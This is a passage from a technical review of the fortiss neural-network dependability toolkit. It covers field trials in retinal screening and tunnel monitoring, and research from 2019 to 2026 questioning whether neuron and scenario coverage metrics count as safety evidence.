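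Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg noted that their diagram might not be complete. It shows where each measurement fits but includes no rule for deciding whether the results together establish the top goal. It also contains only supporting evidence, whereas the current version of the notation, in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), allows counterarguments.

The researchers reported only one practical use in the toolkit paper, at Audi, which helped to fund their work. A proprietary version had been used to assess a component for level-3 highway driving, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions but the driver must take over on request. They wrote in the abstract that the toolkit had improved the component's quality, and in the text that it had helped in understanding the component, but they published no measurements to support either claim. fortiss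 still includes the open-source version in its *Software* list, where it excludes liability for "these research prototypes".

### Trials in eye screening and road tunnels

More detailed results came from two trials in 2019 and 2020, neither of which involved driving. They were part of FED4SAE, an EU-funded programme that gives small companies access to technology and expertise. The Irish company Ubotica was developing a network to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, and the Turkish company ISSD wanted to detect pedestrians and stationary vehicles in road tunnels. Staff from fortiss and both companies reported the results in *Application of the Neural Network Dependability Kit in Real-World Environments* (Sahu, Vállez and colleagues, 2020).

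The trials tested only parts of the toolkit. fortiss and the developers worked closely together, so they chose the metrics in discussions instead of following the GSN diagram. Neither team used scenario coverage, because Ubotica's retinal images had too few labels and ISSD considered a tunnel constant enough to control the variety of scenarios by hand. They didn't use formal verification either, because the developers didn't understand the networks' features well enough to write rules about them.

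Ubotica started with a network that had learned to classify everyday photos, added two layers, and trained it on a public collection of 35,126 retinal images. The developers tracked the coverage of neuron pairs in the last added layer, whose 512 neurons have 523,264 possible pair patterns. During training, the coverage rose from 0.36 to 0.64 and then fell to about 0.34. They attributed the rise to the network learning features of the retina, and the fall to it forgetting features of everyday photos. They concluded that fewer neurons would be enough and that they could prune the network, removing parts to make it smaller and faster.

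In June 2018, Cheng and colleagues treated low neuron coverage as a reason to find inputs that trigger the missing patterns, whereas Ubotica treated it as a reason to remove neurons. Low coverage can mean either that the test inputs are incomplete or that the network has neurons it doesn't need, so developers need other evidence to tell which. Ubotica used a different measure to choose what to remove. In each round, it deleted the 2% of the network's channels (groups of neurons that detect the same feature) whose outputs were most often zero, then trained the network for another ten passes through the data.

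Ubotica removed 74% of the network, which cut prediction time by more than half and lowered total accuracy only from 0.770 to 0.769. In its press release *Medical technology* (2021), fortiss credited the reduction to a neuron coverage metric and wrote that it had not significantly affected accuracy. But accuracy on diseased eyes fell from 0.630 to 0.591, so the smaller network would miss 409 of every 1,000 diseased eyes instead of 370. Total accuracy barely reflects this loss because most of the images show no disease. A program that always answered "healthy" would be right for 73.5% of the whole collection. Accuracy on diseased eyes matters more for screening, and a severity-weighted metric like the one from June 2018 could have drawn attention to the drop.

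In the noise tests, Gaussian noise lowered the network's confidence by about 50% on diseased eyes and 10% on healthy ones. Salt-and-pepper noise, which scatters black and white dots over the image, lowered it by about 80% on healthy eyes and 5% on diseased ones. The developers suspected that Gaussian noise hides the signs of disease, while the dots look like small lesions. This explanation fits the figures, but they didn't test it.

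The runtime monitor flagged 27 of 3,483 retinal images. The network had misclassified nine of those 27, but it had made 784 errors in total, so the monitor missed 775. Ubotica's application also uses the stored patterns to show doctors the training images whose patterns are most similar to that of the patient's image, so that they can compare the cases themselves.

In the tunnel trial, 40 images gave a neuron coverage of 25.39%, and 509 images gave 25.58%. Any single image already gives 25% for pairs of neurons, so hundreds more revealed almost no new patterns. Sahu and colleagues again took this as a sign that the network was larger than necessary and recommended pruning.

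ISSD learned more from perturbation loss, since noise cut the network's confidence by 95% on average. The company trained new models on noisy images, including one that performed better in snow and haze and another that performed better with camera noise. It chose the second because camera noise can occur anywhere in a tunnel, while weather affects only the cameras near the entrance and exit. But conditions at those cameras do change, which weakens the case for leaving out scenario coverage.

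ISSD tested the final system in a working tunnel. According to fortiss's *Case study Smart Tunnel*, it produced about 50% fewer false alarms than its predecessor without missing any incidents. The predecessor used conventional image processing, so the improvement could have come from the switch to a neural network, the training on noisy images, fortiss's advice or all three. Neither ISSD nor Ubotica developed a comparable network without the toolkit, so the gains in either trial can't be attributed to the metrics.

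## Criticism and revision of coverage as safety evidence (2019 to 2026)

Most criticism after 2018 targeted neuron coverage and similar measures from other research groups, and it applies to the fortiss measures only where they rest on the same assumptions. Two papers addressed the fortiss measures directly. In 2021 Cheng, who had moved to DENSO, revised the idea of equivalence classes behind scenario coverage, and in 2024 two engineers in Munich tried the toolkit's metrics on stop signs and railway tracks.

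### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

The early case for neuron coverage relied on adversarial examples found by programs that searched for inputs with new activations. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) argued that these finds were due to the search rather than to the coverage measure. A coverage measure divides all possible inputs into small regions, such as one for each on-off pattern of the neurons. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples lay almost everywhere across these regions, while natural images were very sparse. A program that searches for adversarial examples will therefore find some whichever regions it targets.

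Li and his co-authors found no correlation in natural images between a test set's coverage and the number of images the network misclassified. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarizes their explanation that the regions may be too coarse for adversarial examples and too fine for natural errors. An image and its altered copy can fall in the same region even though the network classifies only one of them correctly, and natural errors are so rare that most regions contain none.

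This argument carries over to pairs of neurons. The neurons for "nose" and "red" can both be on for a picture the network classifies correctly and for an altered copy it gets wrong, and either picture covers the pattern. In a second paper, *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019), Li, Cao and colleagues listed DeepCT, whose dense coverage matches the fortiss count, among structural measures and said they were sceptical of using such measures to find errors.

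Larger studies followed. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared 100 networks using 25 metrics and concluded that improving coverage did not help improve robustness. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, deliberately raised neuron coverage to see how it affected the tests. They modified two standard methods for generating adversarial examples by adding a term that rewards more even activation within each layer, so that more neurons exceed the threshold. Using eight networks, two of which steer cars, they generated 2,095 test sets containing more than 200,000 images. For each of three qualities that a test set should have, they calculated 64 correlations with neuron coverage.

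| Quality of the test set | Strong positive correlations (of 64) | Negative correlations (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Its images fool the network | 2 | 33 |
| Its images look natural | 1 | 44 |
| The network's answers are spread evenly over the classes | 3 | 21 |

The design may exaggerate the harm, because a method that must also even out the activations has fewer ways to make the network err. Harel-Canada and colleagues warned against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they did not call it useless. The fortiss group had proposed using missing neuron patterns as such a goal.

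However, they counted single neurons, and full pair coverage of a layer is a stricter measure. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that no theory guarantees that a stricter measure will find more faults, and that experiments have not settled the question.

*Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) includes a small experiment with the measure by Sun and colleagues that is closest to MC/DC. That measure is based on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. Across 200 test sets of 1,000 images, coverage tended to be lower when the share of adversarial images was higher, with a correlation of −0.54. This is evidence against treating high coverage as a sign that a test set reveals errors, though it comes from one network and one attack. The result may also not transfer to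 the fortiss measure, which pairs neurons within a layer.

All these studies depend on how one counts errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) points out that many images fail for the same reason, so a hundred misclassified images may reveal only one fault. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage differs from the ability to reveal faults, because a test set of only unusual cases may reveal many faults and still cover little. They would prefer to evaluate coverage measures on networks with known faults.

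Kim and colleagues mainly criticized a newer measure called neural coverage (NLC), which adds up how strongly neurons' outputs vary, separately and together. If two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 in one neuron, the variance is 100, but two further tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduce it to 62.5, so more testing lowers the score. NLC's inventors had proposed ignoring tests that lower the score, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same images 20 times and found differences of up to 10.42%. Neuron k-activation coverage avoids both problems because a pattern stays counted once it has occurred, whatever the order of the tests. The figure also can never exceed 100%. The review therefore supports fortiss's way of counting as a record of progress, but it does not show that this progress makes a network safer.

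Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to language models with 12 million to 7 billion parameters. They started with 5,000 texts that a model handled correctly and added altered copies that it got wrong, which usually raised coverage. To find out whether the errors were responsible, they repeated the test with copies that had similar alterations, such as "Htow" for "How", but did not change the model's answer. Coverage rose almost as much. Across 33 comparisons, the copies that the model got wrong raised it by only about 0.3 percentage points more on average, so most of the increase came from the texts being new.

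The measures worked better for detecting variety. In 26 of 33 configurations they reflected how widely the texts differed, and in 30 of 33 they reflected how evenly the texts were spread over the categories. Ren and colleagues used coverage to guide the generation of new tests, which increased the number of adversarial examples by less than 5%.

The study left out on-off combinations of neurons on the grounds that the computation is exponential. The computation does grow exponentially with the number of neurons in each combination, but for pairs it grows only with the square of the layer's width. A layer of 4,096 neurons has about 33.5 million pair patterns, and NLC, which the study did test, also requires a value for every pair of neurons in a layer. Including pair patterns would have been feasible, and without them the study provides only indirect evidence about the fortiss measure.

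Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested the fortiss version itself. Amit Sahu had also led the report on the eye-screening and tunnel trials, so this was not an outside assessment. Their network missed 3.33% of the stop signs in ordinary test images. They then altered images to produce the missing neuron patterns until every pair pattern had occurred. The network missed 98.33% of the signs in the altered images. Sahu and Carlan took such results as a sign that the toolkit's metrics can uncover critical cases. But an image altered to force a rare pattern may not resemble anything a camera would record, and they had no control like Ren's harmless alterations.

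### When inputs in the same class behave differently

Scenario coverage avoids part of this criticism because it counts labelled features of the data. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defends a related measure in the same way, one that compares natural data sets by the combinations of values in them. It also claims that its results falsify the first experiments by Li's group, arguing that counting data is equivalent to looking at a network's input layer. This claim is too strong, because Li's group examined patterns inside networks, and their finding can be right even if combinations in the data do predict errors.

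The more serious objection to scenario coverage is that one test may not represent the other inputs in its class. In their second paper, Li and colleagues explained that coverage works for ordinary programs because inputs that run the same part of a program tend either all to cause an error or all to cause none, so one test can stand for the rest. But a class such as "rain, night" contains countless images, and a network may detect the car ahead in one and miss it in the next. Covering the class shows how the network handled the images in the data set, but little about how it would handle others.

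Cheng accepted this objection. In *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement*, Cheng and Yan (2021) cited the May 2018 paper as an example of dividing up inputs for testing, and added that inputs in the same part are not guaranteed to produce similar behaviour. They also cited Li's first paper as evidence that structural coverage of networks has limited applicability.

They replaced the equivalence class with a believed equivalence, an equivalence class accepted only as long as all known test cases in it give the same result. Experts first choose the operating conditions and their values. An evaluation function then gives each test case a result, for example "true" if the network's answer about a vehicle ahead matches reality. The requirement for any two test cases a and b is:

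if a and b have the same value for every operating condition, then result(a) = result(b)

This requirement is weak because it is only for equal results, so a class in which the network misses every vehicle also passes. A class with a single test case passes because there is nothing to compare it with. If the 11 images from the CARLA example belonged to 11 different scenarios, they would demonstrate believed equivalence whatever the detector did.

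Cheng and Yan illustrated how a belief can fail. Experts may expect a detector to find the vehicle ahead on any straight road in sunny weather, and all the test images may agree. Then a new image shows a white truck on a snow-covered road, and the detector misses it. If the network is at fault, engineers should correct it. If they consider the network sound and the class too coarse, they can refine the class in two ways:

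- They can add a condition, such as whether there is snow.
- They can split an existing value, for example dividing "vehicle ahead" into white vehicles and vehicles of other colours.

Splitting a value resolves a contradiction only if the split separates the new case from the earlier ones with a different result. Adding a condition always works, because Cheng and Yan define the condition to separate the new case from all earlier ones. Adding a condition can therefore remove any contradiction from the records without changing the network, which will still miss the white truck. The useful product for a safety case is the newly named hazard, which engineers still have to deal with.

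Either change can also invalidate an earlier claim of 100% coverage. Take a data set with full pair coverage of 40 two-valued conditions, which has 3,120 cells. Suppose one snowy image is added, along with a two-valued condition for snow, which creates 160 more cells. The old images fill the 80 cells without snow and the snowy image fills 40 of the others, so 40 are empty and coverage drops to 98.8%. Cheng and Yan showed that the number of extra tests needed to restore full coverage has a polynomial limit, which is 160 in this example. A single additional image would be enough here if it showed snow and the opposite value of every other condition in the first snowy image. Coverage would then be 100% again with only two snowy images, which provide very little evidence about driving in snow.

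### The lane-keeping and cruise-control tests

To test the refinement, Cheng and Yan trained two small networks on public examples from the software company MathWorks. The inputs were numbers, so a program could split the classes without human help. The first network keeps a car in its lane and was 99.8% accurate. It takes six inputs and outputs a steering angle, which they sorted into five categories from "strong left" to "strong right".

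Each input's range began as a single interval. Whenever two cases fell into the same interval for every input but led to different steering, the program split one of the intervals. It chose where to cut by moving the new case step by step towards its nearest earlier neighbours until the steering changed. An exact optimisation is possible for ReLU networks but takes too long for large ones.

| Input | Intervals after 1,000 cases | Intervals after 80,000 cases | After 1,000 cases, inputs tried in reverse order |
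|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways velocity | 28 | 41 | 1 |
| Yaw rate | 14 | 22 | 3 |
| Sideways deviation | 13 | 18 | 9 |
| Relative yaw angle | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| Previous steering angle | 2 | 16 | 16 |
| Measured disturbance | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The program always tried to split the first input first. When Cheng and Yan reversed the order, sideways velocity was not split at all, so its 28 intervals do not show that it matters most. New splits became rare after 40,000 cases, which Cheng and Yan attributed to most new cases agreeing with existing ones. Some of that agreement may mean little, because a case counts as consistent when its class contains no earlier cases. The final intervals form about 11.7 million classes, and 80,000 cases can occupy at most 0.7% of them.

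The second network controls a car's speed and was 98.0% accurate. After 10,000 cases, the program had split the car's own speed into 307 intervals, the distance to the car ahead into 70 and the relative speed into five. Cheng and Yan suggested that own speed and distance may be the main factors in the network's decisions. But the program also tried them in that order, and Cheng and Yan did not report a run with the order reversed for this network.

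In both tests, the program separated different driving commands, whether or not they were correct. The tests show that refinement can be automated when the inputs are a few numbers. For camera images, a person still has to think of conditions such as snow.

### Finding gaps in the data

The best defence of scenario coverage is that engineers can use it to decide what data to collect next. Sahu and Carlan's trials contain one example that supports this defence and one that counts against it. In the supporting example, their stop-sign network was meant to work in all weather, but the test data contained no snow. The coverage count revealed this missing combination, and when they added artificial snow to the images, the share of missed stop signs rose from 3.33% to 32.6%.

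In the other trial, a network marked the railway tracks in pictures taken from trains and trams. The test data contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, a pair coverage of 99.71%. The weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, with none for fog. Adding artificial fog to the pictures lowered the network's score for matching the correct areas from 57.68% to 43.87%, a weakness that could not be seen from the coverage figure. Sahu and Carlan concluded that engineers should include every label relevant to the intended use, but they had no method for checking that a list is complete.

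They also objected that a single image can cover a critical scenario, so high coverage does not mean balanced data. This is true when all weights are 1. Higher weights only raise the minimum number of images for each combination, so sunny days can still dominate the data. The suggestions for new data also need checking. Sahu and Carlan gave the example of sunny weather with snow and a rainbow, which may increase coverage but is rare and hard to photograph.

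Sahu and Carlan were cautious about using such metrics in safety arguments, because measuring a property such as robustness to noise does not guarantee that the network has it, and engineers have to find suitable target values by experimenting with many data sets. They proposed using several metrics together and checking each time whether the added data make the network perform worse, since good test data should expose defects. This check ties coverage to actual failures, which the 2018 measures did not do. But fog and snow make most vision tasks harder, so a drop in performance does not prove that using a metric led to a good choice of data. Sahu and Carlan did not compare their data with equally difficult images chosen without the metrics.

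Road-vehicle standards allow such measures but do not specify how to use them. Cheng and Yan noted that ISO TR 4804, a 2020 report on the safety of automated driving, recommends equivalence classes to avoid excessive testing but does not define them mathematically. ISO 21448, the 2022 standard on hazards that arise even when nothing is broken, requires data sets to approximate the real world well but, according to Sahu and Carlan, gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. A manufacturer could offer pair coverage as part of its evidence that a data set meets this requirement, but would have to justify its own list of conditions, weights and target.

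Researchers continue to count combinations, as WM-Cov does for simulated driving. In Kim and colleagues' input distribution coverage, a second network learns features from the data and a program counts their combinations. They report that this measure correlates strongly with fault detection. It could help with conditions that nobody thought to label, but an assessor would find a learned feature harder to interpret than a label such as "fog". *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a review of 89 papers, still lists the link between structural coverage, which is measured inside the network, and the aims of testing as an open challenge.

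In their second 2019 paper, Li's group meanwhile used a network's neurons to estimate its error rate in the setting where people would use it, which a coverage figure cannot provide. To avoid labelling every image collected there, they selected a small sample whose activations in the last hidden layer resembled those of the whole collection. This took about half as many labelled images as random sampling for the same precision. It also worked for steering networks when the group covered parts of the camera image or changed the lighting.
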